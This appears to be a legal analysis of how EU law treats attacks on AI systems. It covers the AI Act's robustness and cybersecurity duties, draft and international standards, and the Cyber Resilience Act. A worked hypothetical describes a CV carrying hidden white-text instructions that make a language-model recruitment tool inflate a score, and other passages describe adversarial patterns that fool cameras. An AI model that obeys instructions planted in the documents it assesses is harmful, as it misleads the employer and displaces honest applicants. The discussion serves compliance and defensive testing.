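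Paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures" against errors, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions against attacks. Other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, expressly require both. The omission is awkward because some of the best protection for a weak model is organisational, such as having trained staff look at doubtful cases.

Providers can probably count such measures anyway. The opening sentence of paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient without prescribing how, and Article 9 requires providers to consider training for deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use their systems. Deployers must also take organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, so a provider could use those instructions to require that a person check certain results. Relying on such checks alone would put the provider in a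 weaker position, because paragraph 5 also requires technical solutions.

The requirement to perform "consistently" throughout the lifecycle raises a problem specific to security, because a better attack can lower the robust accuracy of an unchanged model. Providers should not be in breach simply because someone publishes such an attack, but they can't treat the original score as valid forever. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variation in a measure such as accuracy could count as consistency, but the Act doesn't specify how much variation is too much.

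### How much risk may remain

Articles 8 and 9 show that a system can be "resilient" under Article 15 even if some attacks succeed; no provider could stop every attack. Under Article 8, as given in Springlex's *Article 8 Compliance with the requirements*, compliance depends on a system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The state of the art here means methods that specialists accept, so a provider doesn't have to use every defence that appears in a new paper, but it can't rely on the methods of ten years ago either.

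The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

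Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A risk that can be mitigated but not eliminated is still covered, so adversarial examples are not excluded just because nobody knows how to eliminate them. Providers can mitigate the risk by adversarial training, by restricting what the system can do or by warning deployers.

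Article 9 also requires providers to balance the requirements against one another. This matters because a defence can make a system less accurate. If adversarial training roughly doubled the X-ray system's errors on unaltered pictures, as it did on CIFAR-10, the provider could reasonably choose to control who can alter the files instead of using it. A provider of face recognition for border checks might accept the lower accuracy, because impostors have an obvious reason to try to fool the system.

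### Whether the duty is enforceable

Article 9's weak point is that it doesn't say who decides whether a risk is "acceptable", or by what standard. The 2021 proposal used the same word, and *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised that version as unworkable. The paper supported amendments that would have made reasonableness and the balance of costs and benefits part of the decision. The final text requires providers to identify only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, but it still doesn't define an acceptable risk.

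Teichmann reads the Act in line with the principle from safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, providers must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. For example, a filter against altered inputs might cost €200,000 a year and prevent an average of €150,000 of harm. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would not require the filter. Teichmann's reading probably would, because the cost is only a third higher than the benefit. A literal reading of "technically feasible" would require it at almost any price.

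Teichmann's reading seems the most workable of these, although the principle does not appear in the Act. Under this reading, providers should not deploy a system if the remaining risk is unacceptable even after they have used the best available measures. The Act therefore doesn't require providers to eliminate adversarial examples, but for some uses, being unable to do so could be a reason to keep a product off the market.

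Authorities should find it fairly easy to act against a provider that has ignored adversarial examples, which are a known risk because the Act names them. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. If a provider has no record of such a test, an authority can establish a breach without proving that an attack succeeded. It could also act against a provider that omitted a cheap and widely used protection, or that learned of a successful attack and did nothing.

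The Act is harder to enforce against a provider that does the minimum. The provider chooses its own thresholds, which only have to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". If it sets a limit of 10% on the share of attacks that succeed, and its tests record 8%, an authority that objects has to explain why 10% was too high, and the Act sets no figure it can cite. The authority could run its own, stronger attacks and show that the real rate was 40%, but it would need expertise that many public bodies may lack.

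Guidance could narrow this gap. The July amendments confirm that the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, but set no deadline for those on Article 15. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out in May and help providers decide whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. Neither the draft nor the July amendments explain what level of resistance to attack is appropriate. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail, but most are unfinished.

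myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a page for companies preparing to comply, gives a maximum penalty of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities will supervise most providers, but the Commission's AI Office will supervise many of the systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The July amendments allow the AI Office to inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines.

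### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under these rules, only providers of models with "systemic risk" have a security duty. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what their providers must do. They must evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should evaluate a model before its first release in particular, and that the testers can be the company's own staff or independent outsiders.

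These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The developer of a leading language model must therefore already test it against attack, but the provider of a recruitment tool built on that model has no such duty under Article 15 until December 2027.

A court is unlikely to give much weight to the difference between "adequate" and the "appropriate" level in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues note that the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions use a single word for both, and all the official language versions are equally authentic. They still consider it possible that "adequate" sets a lower standard, since a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider can't foresee every threat.

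It is less clear whether Article 55 covers adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues argue that it does, because the recitals mention the circumvention of safety measures and "cyberattacks", a term they read as including the attacks listed in Article 15. But much of the wording seems to be about protecting the model from theft. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, for example, describes security for the model and its physical infrastructure, but physical security doesn't prevent a model from following instructions in a malicious email.

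The duty to test covers manipulated inputs more clearly, but only when they pose systemic risks, which have to be large in scale. A prompt injection that leaks one person's messages would not normally qualify, though an attack that worked against millions of email assistants might.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes a similar division. Its security commitment deals mainly with model theft and unauthorised access or release, while a separate commitment on safety measures covers resistance to jailbreaks. Neither commitment sets a maximum success rate for prompt injection.

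Providers may use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that don't must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. Only a harmonised standard, not the Code, can create a legal presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025).

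Article 55 has no equivalent of the robustness duty in Article 15, so it doesn't require a model to cope with noisy data or changed conditions. Neither Article 55 nor the robustness duty applies to general-purpose models without systemic risk. A company that builds a high-risk product on one of these models must itself make sure the product complies. The July amendments make this easier by requiring the model's supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide.

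### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose that in 2028 an employer uses a new recruitment tool in which a language model reads each CV and gives it a score out of 100. An applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the model that this candidate is outstanding and should get at least 95. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model reads it and gives the applicant 96 instead of 55.

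The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, so the tool is high-risk. Employment is one of the uses in Annex III, so Article 15 will apply to new tools from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The Act does not define "unauthorised third party", and the applicant may not be one. The employer invited applicants to send CVs, and this one did so through the normal website. Every applicant tries to influence the result, and nobody would call a well-written CV an attack. Arguably, the applicant had permission to use the system and merely used it dishonestly.

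The better reading is that the applicant had permission to submit a CV but not to give the model instructions. Paragraph 5 refers to unauthorised parties who alter outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, and it doesn't require them to break in. Unlike a well-written CV, the hidden line exploits a vulnerability, because it works only because the model can't reliably separate instructions from the text it is assessing. Paragraph 5 also expressly mentions adversarial examples, and people who use them often have permission to submit inputs, like the traveller who shows a face to a border camera. If that permission made them "authorised", the mention of adversarial examples would lose much of its purpose.

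A provider that persuaded a court that the applicant was authorised might not be better off. Its system could then fall under paragraph 4, which covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people. That paragraph requires the system to be "as resilient as possible", which is the stricter of the two standards.

The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but the hidden line fits its description of adversarial examples because the applicant designed the line to cause the model to make a mistake. The tool's purpose is to assess candidates, and the score of 96 did not reflect this candidate's qualifications, so it would be unconvincing for the provider to reply that the model made no mistake because it followed an instruction correctly.

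The test that Nolte and colleagues propose also points to an AI-specific vulnerability here, because a program that counted keywords would ignore the instruction. A hidden list of popular skills could fool that program too, so the provider would instead have to deal with it under the general duty in paragraph 5.

The provider could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable, because David C of the National Cyber Security Centre described almost exactly this trick in December 2025. At a minimum, the provider should have included the risk in its assessment, tested the tool with manipulated CVs before selling it, and set a limit in advance on how many could succeed.

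As a simple protection, the tool could convert each CV into an image and read only the text a person would see, which would remove white text. It could also show the recruiter any hidden text it found. Rejecting those CVs automatically would be risky, because some document templates contain hidden text the applicant doesn't know about. The provider should also limit what the model can do. If the model can only suggest a score, and can't reject candidates or send messages, a successful attack does less damage.

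These measures would not stop every attempt, since an applicant could write an instruction in visible text and disguise it as part of a reference letter. Suppose the provider limits the success rate of such attempts to 1% and tests 2,000 manipulated CVs, and the system wrongly recommends 14 of them (0.7%) for interview. If an employer later receives 300 applications with similar instructions, about two will succeed.

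Whether that is acceptable depends on who is harmed. Article 9 is about health, safety and fundamental rights, so the harm to honest applicants who lose their places on the shortlist is more serious than the time an employer wastes on two interviews. Two undeserved interviews among 10,000 applications might be acceptable if a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV. The same success rate would be harder to defend if the tool made the final decision on its own.

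The Act puts no duty on the applicant, though the applicant may still face consequences under other laws or lose the job. If applicants later find a wording that gets past the tool, that alone won't prove that the provider broke the law. But the provider must take account of what it learns after the sale, so it would probably be in breach if it knew about the new wording and left the tool unchanged.

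## How standards turn a legal duty into tests

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't specify what a provider should test or when a result is good enough. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details. The European standard for protecting high-risk AI systems against attacks, prEN 18282, was still a draft in late 2026. It seems to set out a process for choosing and testing protections, without setting a score that every product must reach. Standards for face and fingerprint readers show that more exact testing is possible, at least for attacks that a laboratory can list and repeat.

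### From request to legal effect

The Commission requests harmonised standards from standards bodies, which are private organisations and can refuse. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't vote.

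A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national members collect comments and vote. The committee then revises the text, and the members normally hold a second, formal vote before publication. A product that meets the published standard gains the presumption of conformity under the AI Act only after the Commission has assessed the standard, found it satisfactory and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

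In February 2026 the European Commission described its checklist for assessing standards. A standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. For example, a rule that a hospital's tumour detector must reject any X-ray file without a valid digital signature would fit these criteria well, but a rule that the provider must employ experienced testers would not.

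Suppose the provider of a CV-scoring tool follows a cited cybersecurity standard. An authority that doubts the tool's security would have to show that the provider didn't meet the standard, or that the tool breaks the Act anyway. A provider that doesn't follow the standard can still comply with the Act, but it has to show that its protections are appropriate. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which an annex to the standard lists.

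Article 43 of the Act lets providers of some biometric systems, such as cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd, assess their own products only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they must bring in an outside body to do the assessment.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard doesn't satisfy the Act.

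### Missed deadlines

The European Commission made its first standardisation request in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final Act, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later, which the standards bodies also missed.

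In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which CEN-CENELEC did not name. If a draft passed its enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

Skipping the vote saves time, but the committee then defers any comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. Suppose a national body supports prEN 18282 but points out that its tests don't cover attackers who know how a defence works. The committee could correct this before publication under the normal procedure, but with the shortcut the gap would remain in the published standard, and the Commission would have to decide whether it was serious enough to justify refusing citation.

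The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026 and ran until July. The draft's catalogue entry at iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date, slightly later than CEN and CENELEC had planned. In early November, the German standards body DIN still listed only the May draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so another long delay could require an extension or a new request.

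A standard can fail its enquiry, as EN 18286 did. This standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider follows for development, testing and record-keeping. According to ETUC's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the enquiry ended in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. Too few members were in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population.

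The committee revised the text, and by July *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed EN 18286 as published. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that on 19 October the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal. It was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. If prEN 18282 is published in January and its assessment takes about as long, the Commission could cite it in spring 2027, more than half a year before Article 15 begins to apply.

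EN 18286 can't fill the gap in the meantime, because a provider that meets it is presumed to satisfy the Act's quality management rules in Article 17 but not its cybersecurity rules. The provider may have an excellent procedure for approving test results and still have a CV tool that follows hidden instructions.

### What prEN 18282 contains

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18282, the provider first describes the circumstances in which its system will operate, then identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats and works out which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft covers only AI-specific weaknesses and leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards.

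The section on measures follows Article 15 closely. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and divides the measures for each into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. For the tumour detector, prevention might mean restricting who can alter X-ray files, and detection might mean comparing each file with the copy stored in the scanner. "Control" in the draft means limiting the consequences of an attack, for instance by having a radiologist check every result that would end a patient's treatment.

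The draft also settles some questions that the Act leaves open. Its scope expressly includes organisational measures, which Article 15(5) doesn't mention, although an annex of organisational controls is only a recommendation. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and a hidden line in a CV fits the indirect kind. However, the section on threats to generative models is only about a page long and, unlike the other sections on attacks, has no separate headings for prevention, detection and so on.

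The draft standard defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. The Act refers to inputs designed to make a model err, without limiting the size of the change, but the draft requires a "small perturbation" compared with a typical input. A wig or a large sticker might not qualify. The draft's separate definition of model evasion is broader and would probably cover both. The section on measures applies to "adversarial attacks or model evasion", but a provider could still use the narrower definition to justify testing only invisible changes. The Commission's request forbids definitions that contradict the Act's purpose, so the committee should remove the word "small" or explain that evasion includes larger changes.

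### What the "objective criteria" are likely to be

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. This wording follows the Commission's request for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. iTeh sells the complete draft. The free preview ends partway through the definitions, but its introduction and table of contents give a good idea of the approach.

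The part on adversarial testing has headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and carrying out tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge matters because many defences look strong until someone tries an adaptive attack. Another heading covers "life cycle triggers", presumably events such as retraining that require the provider to test again.

The section on acceptance criteria for these tests shares a single page with four other headings, so it has room for a general rule, such as an instruction to set limits before testing and compare the results with them, but probably not for a table of maximum success rates for different attacks and products. The draft's introduction also makes such fixed limits seem unlikely, because it accepts that nobody can eliminate every risk and lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another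 measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

The standard therefore seems to prescribe mainly a process in which the provider sets any numerical thresholds. "Objective" would then mean that someone else can check whether the provider followed the process and met its own thresholds. Two providers of tumour detectors could still set different thresholds.

This could cause trouble when the Commission assesses the standard. A provider that may choose its own limits and replace recommended techniques with others has much of the freedom that the checklist is meant to restrict. When the Commission reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was how detailed their technical requirements were. But under the request, the standards bodies must reflect accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. Researchers haven't produced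 a proven defence against adversarial examples, so the drafters can hardly demand one.

### Who gets to see the work

The people who write these criteria influence how much risk the public has to accept, but their committee, JTC 21, doesn't publish its minutes or the names of its experts' employers. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the work and that the Commission should make the process more open.

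In its reply, the European Commission accepted that the public has a right to see harmonised standards once the Commission has cited them, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that they form part of EU law. But it argued that a draft has no legal effect and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. ETUC, the trade union confederation that runs the newsletter, reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered the survey and cautions that the respondents may not be fully representative.

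In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

Companies need to help write the standards because they know how their systems fail and what tests cost. But they will also have to pass the tests, which gives them a reason to prefer lenient ones. Publishing who employs the experts writing the standards, and why they rejected stricter tests, would let outsiders judge whether a lenient rule is due to technical limits or commercial convenience.

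### Methods without a pass mark: ISO/IEC 24029

Two other sets of standards deal with the same weakness, but neither gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The first is ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview that sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's output stays within certain limits. Part 3 covers statistical methods, and ETUC reported that the final ballot on it would run until 27 April 2026.

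A tester might use a formal method to prove that no change in brightness of up to 5% can alter the tumour detector's answer for a particular X-ray. With a statistical method, the tester might try 10,000 random variations of the X-ray and estimate how often the answer changes. Random testing is a good way to study the effects of a new scanner or a poor exposure, but a weak way to study an attacker. If one variation in a million changes the answer, a test of 10,000 has about a 99% chance of missing it, but an attacker who calculates how to alter the image may find it in seconds.

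Formal proofs don't have this problem. Like other certificates, though, they cover only the changes the tester has specified, and they become impractical for very large networks. The series helps a provider choose a method and describe its results, but it doesn't set how robust a network has to be.

A provider may use ISO/IEC 24029 for the tests in prEN 18282, but the draft doesn't require it or any other standard. The Commission is also cautious about adopting international standards for the AI Act. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because the two define "risk" differently and have different aims.

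### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, published TS 104 223 in April 2025. This technical specification is based on a British government code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Its 13 principles cover each stage from design to the disposal of data and models. ETSI has since turned it into a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

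The ETSI text requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and to test their security before release. It also sensibly requires a developer that identifies a threat it can't resolve to tell the organisations that operate the system. For example, the maker of a language model would have to warn the company building a CV tool about prompt injection, so that the company could restrict what the tool can do.

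These requirements are easier to apply than a mathematical method because they set out what each company in the supply chain should do. But they don't define how well a system must withstand an attack. Two companies could test their CV tools, find that attacks succeed 1% of the time on one and 20% on the other, and both claim to have followed the principle on testing.

Buyers may also misread the title "European Standard", which means that national standards organisations approved the text through the European procedure, not that the standard is harmonised under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request only to CEN and CENELEC, although it told them to take ETSI's work into account, particularly on cybersecurity. A provider could use EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but an authority wouldn't have to presume that the provider's system complies with Article 15.

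### How laboratories test fake faces and fingers

ISO/IEC 30107 covers attempts to fool face, fingerprint and other biometric readers with physical fakes such as a printed photograph, a silicone mask or a finger moulded from gelatine. The standard calls these "presentation attacks" because the attacker presents the fake to the sensor. Part 1, published in 2016, defines the terms. Part 3, published in 2017 and revised in 2023, explains how to test products and report the results.

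Testers first divide the fakes into "species", each made in the same way. Silicone masks of 20 different people made with the same recipe belong to one species, for example, and videos of those people shown on a tablet belong to another. For each species, testers calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):

APCER = fakes classified as genuine / fakes presented.

Suppose a laboratory tests a bank's face login, using each species 200 times:

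| Species | Fakes presented | Classified as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Videos on a tablet | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Silicone masks | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Across all 600 attempts, the error rate is 8%. That average would be misleading, because a thief who knows about the weakness will use a mask. The standard requires a separate error rate for each attack species and uses the highest rate among attacks of comparable difficulty to describe the product's resistance to them. So the bank can't improve its result by adding hundreds of easy tests with photographs.

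Testers must also measure how often the product rejects real customers. If it mistakes 30 of 1,000 genuine attempts for fakes, this second error rate is 3%. If testers measured only APCER, a manufacturer could achieve a perfect score with a reader that rejects everyone.

A fake that gets past the detector doesn't necessarily open the account, because the system must also match it to the customer. If 30 of the 40 undetected masks also match, the attack succeeds against the whole system in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. The standard has a separate measure for this rate, so a laboratory can report results for both the detector and the complete product.

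Like the ISO/IEC 24029 series, ISO/IEC 30107 doesn't set a maximum error rate, so buyers and certification schemes set their own. Google, for instance, has capped the success rate of simpler fakes at 7% for the most trusted class of face and fingerprint unlocking on Android phones. A company that needs more security can ask for a lower rate on the same test.

### Why a list of physical attacks worked

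Laboratories can repeat these tests because the attacks use physical objects. One laboratory can write down how it made a silicone mask, and another can follow the recipe to attack a competing product in much the same way. New kinds of mask take time and money to make, so the list of attack types grows fairly slowly. Fakes also tend to have physical properties that a sensor can check for, such as the flatness of a photograph or the absence of a pulse in a rubber finger. What counts as a failure is also fairly clear, since a login system should never accept a mask.

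Digital adversarial examples are harder to list. Attack software calculates a new alteration for each picture and model, and can do so again with little effort after the developer changes the defence. A collection of 10,000 altered pictures that fooled last year's tumour detector may rarely fool this year's, even though newly calculated ones would. Testers can standardise the attack software, as RobustBench does, but a stronger attack program may appear the following month.

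The success of ISO/IEC 30107 also depends on its limited scope. It doesn't cover attackers who bypass the camera and feed a fake video directly into the bank's software, because they present no object to a sensor. CEN published a separate specification for these injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. Attacks that do use an object can also be hard to list. For example, glasses can be printed with a pattern calculated to fool a particular face recognition model, but the number of possible patterns is practically unlimited, so a laboratory can test only some of them and conclude little about the rest.

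Good results against known types of attack can be uncertain too. If none of 150 masks fools a biometric reader, the masks' true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to masks similar to those tested, not to masks made from a new material.

### Process or performance

A process standard suits a field where attacks change quickly. prEN 18282 is expected to be published more than three and a half years after it was first requested, and a list of attacks fixed at the start would have missed much of what developers now know about prompt injection. A process can also work for very different products. A 1% attack success rate might be tolerable for a tool that suggests which CVs to read first, but not for one that decides whether a patient needs surgery.

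A provider can follow every step in a standard and still sell a weak product. It can choose weak attacks for its tests, assume that attackers know nothing about the system and set a generous limit. If the Commission has cited the standard, the resulting paperwork may protect the provider, because an authority then has to overcome the presumption of conformity. Performance thresholds would make it harder to sell a weak product this way and would let buyers compare products, but they have the same problems as any pass mark for robustness, including the temptation to tune a product to the test.

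ISO/IEC 30107 suggests a compromise in which the standard defines the measurement and others set the limit. The standard for AI cybersecurity could require providers to report a separate success rate for each kind of attack, along with the number of attempts and what the testers knew about the system. Authorities or sector regulators could then set limits for particular uses and change them without revising the standard.

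The CV tool shows how much difference this could make. Its provider set a limit of 1% on the share of manipulated CVs that could succeed, and found 14 successes in 2,000 tests, or 0.7%. Suppose those tests covered four ways of hiding an instruction, with 500 CVs each, and that the successes were 0, 1, 1 and 12. The most successful method would then have worked in 2.4% of cases, well above the limit. If applicants learned which method that was, an employer who received 300 CVs using it could expect about seven undeserved recommendations, rather than the two implied by the average rate.

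Reporting by kind of attack works only if the kinds are really different, which is harder to judge for wordings than for masks. Providers could split one trick into several categories to make their testing look broader, so an outside body would have to maintain the list of techniques and update it more often than a European standard can change. That is more work than letting providers choose, but without it, an authority would have little basis for comparing what different providers call "adequate".

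## Duties under product security law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for connected products, from their design until years after their sale. Manufacturers have had to report exploited weaknesses since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, nobody may put a product on the EU market with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The more workable reading of this ban covers only products open to a specific attack that works in ordinary use, because a strict reading would cover almost any product that contains a trained model. Cars and medical devices have separate rules, which mostly leave it to manufacturers to assess the risk of attacks on models.

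### Which products the Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software whose expected use includes connecting to a device or network. It covers several products that Article 15 of the AI Act generally leaves out. For example, malware scanners aren't normally high-risk AI, but the Cyber Resilience Act lists them as "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale. The list also includes biometric readers, home security cameras and voice assistants for the home.

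It is harder to tell whether the Act covers an online service. The Act covers a phone app together with any server software that its maker developed and that the app needs to work. If an email assistant is an app whose language model runs on its maker's own servers, the Act covers both the app and the model. If the app relies on another company's model, the Act still covers the app but probably not that company's service. The Act generally wouldn't cover a recruitment tool that employers use only through a website.

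The Act defines software as computer code, so it is debatable whether a model sold on its own, which is mainly a file of numbers, counts as a product. That question no longer matters once a company builds the model into a camera, because the duties apply to the whole camera. The camera's maker must also check that components from other suppliers, including free open-source ones, don't make the camera insecure. The Act suggests looking for each component in public vulnerability databases, but these rarely record weaknesses in models, so finding no entry would be little evidence that a model is secure. The maker would learn more from additional security tests, which the Act also suggests.

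### What manufacturers must build in

Suppose a company sells a home security camera that uses a model to detect people and alert the owner. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company must assess the camera's cybersecurity risks before the sale and design it for an "appropriate level" of security based on those risks. Annex I lists more specific requirements. Several concern the product around the model, so they help even when no one can remove the model's weakness. The camera must expose as few points of attack as possible, limit the damage if an attack succeeds and record relevant activity. These records could help with adversarial examples, since a fooled model otherwise tends to leave no trace.

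None of these requirements mentions adversarial examples. Recital 51, in the Act's explanatory introduction, names "data poisoning or adversarial attacks", but only as risks to assess in products that are also high-risk AI systems. The duty for the camera has to come from the general rules. These are broad enough to cover adversarial examples because the Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which isn't limited to coding errors.

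The instructions must also warn users of any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. If certain printed patterns can hide people from the camera, and this creates such a risk, the company should say so. It may be reluctant to, because the warning would also tell people how to avoid the camera, and that would put off most buyers.

### Can anyone sell a product with a model that attackers can fool?

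Article 3 of the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one with the "potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". Products must reach the market without any known exploitable vulnerabilities.

There is a serious case for the strict reading, under which the company can't lawfully sell the camera. Researchers have known for more than a decade that image classifiers are susceptible to adversarial examples, and the AI Act mentions them by name. The definition requires only a potential for effective use, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has attacked this camera. An attacker can develop a pattern on a substitute model and print it on a shirt. The company knows all this before it ships the first camera, and no update will remove the susceptibility.

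The lenient reading relies on the same definition. A burglar can learn from the research that some pattern would probably fool the camera, but he needs one that works on this camera, at night, while he is moving. Until someone finds that pattern, he has nothing he can use effectively.

The rest of the Act also supports the lenient reading. The ban applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Under Recital 51, some manufacturers should assess the risk of adversarial attacks, which would be pointless if they could never sell a product vulnerable to them. Under Recital 55, a requirement may be incompatible with the nature of a product. The manufacturer must then justify this and address the risk another way, for instance by limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users.

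The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) similarly explain that products need not be free of all vulnerabilities and that some flaws are exploitable only in a laboratory. Commission staff wrote the FAQs, which don't state the Commission's official position. Manufacturers have to decide case by case whether a vulnerability is exploitable, considering what access an attacker needs and whether other protections already prevent the attack. In one example, an attacker can skip a phone's password check only by opening the phone and using a laser to cause a fault. The manufacturer may conclude that this isn't an exploitable vulnerability.

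Some attacks, however, need only a printed shirt, not specialised equipment such as a laser. If manufacturers could dismiss every adversarial example as laboratory work until a criminal used one, the word "potential" would lose its meaning. On the best reading, a product isn't unlawful just because its model is generally susceptible to adversarial examples, but it is unlawful if a specific, repeatable attack works in the product's normal surroundings and the manufacturer doesn't deal with it.

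Suppose a researcher tells the company in January 2028 that one pattern hides people from its camera in 60% of attempts at normal distances. The company now knows of an exploitable vulnerability and shouldn't put more of these cameras on the market as they are. It could retrain the model, although another pattern might then work. It could also add a motion sensor that sounds the alarm whether or not the model detects a person, so that fooling the model would no longer get a burglar past the camera unnoticed.

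The word "effectively" leaves room for dispute about success rates. If the camera normally misses 1% of people and a pattern raises this to 3%, a burglar gains very little. For prompt injection, however, a low rate can be enough, because an attacker can easily send thousands of malicious emails. A manufacturer should therefore consider both an attack's success rate per attempt and what it could achieve if repeated a realistic number of times.

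Manufacturers must test their products regularly, record vulnerabilities they become aware of and take account of relevant information from outsiders. These duties reduce the incentive to avoid looking for vulnerabilities, which can arise because the ban covers only known ones. A company that ignored the researcher's email, or never tested its camera against altered inputs, would risk breaching these duties even if it could plausibly deny knowing about the pattern.

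Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission published more than 80 pages of further guidance on 27 July 2026, and that authorities are expected to look to it to interpret the Act consistently. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "exploitable" means.

### New attacks on products already sold

The ban applies to each individual unit when the manufacturer places it on the market. If the researcher finds the pattern while a camera is on a shop's shelf, selling that camera to a customer doesn't breach the ban, but the ban does cover the next batch from the factory. Unlike the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act has no exemption for new units of an old design, so new units of a camera designed in 2026 have to comply if they reach the market after 11 December 2027.

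The company must handle vulnerabilities in cameras it has already sold throughout a support period. This period lasts at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The company must "address and remediate" vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risks they pose. The European Commission's staff explain that this doesn't require a patch for every flaw. Advice on a workaround or on disabling a feature may be enough, so the company can meet the duty even if nobody can fully repair the model. If a very serious weakness can't be adequately remedied, the company may have to withdraw or recall the product, though the staff expect this to be exceptional.

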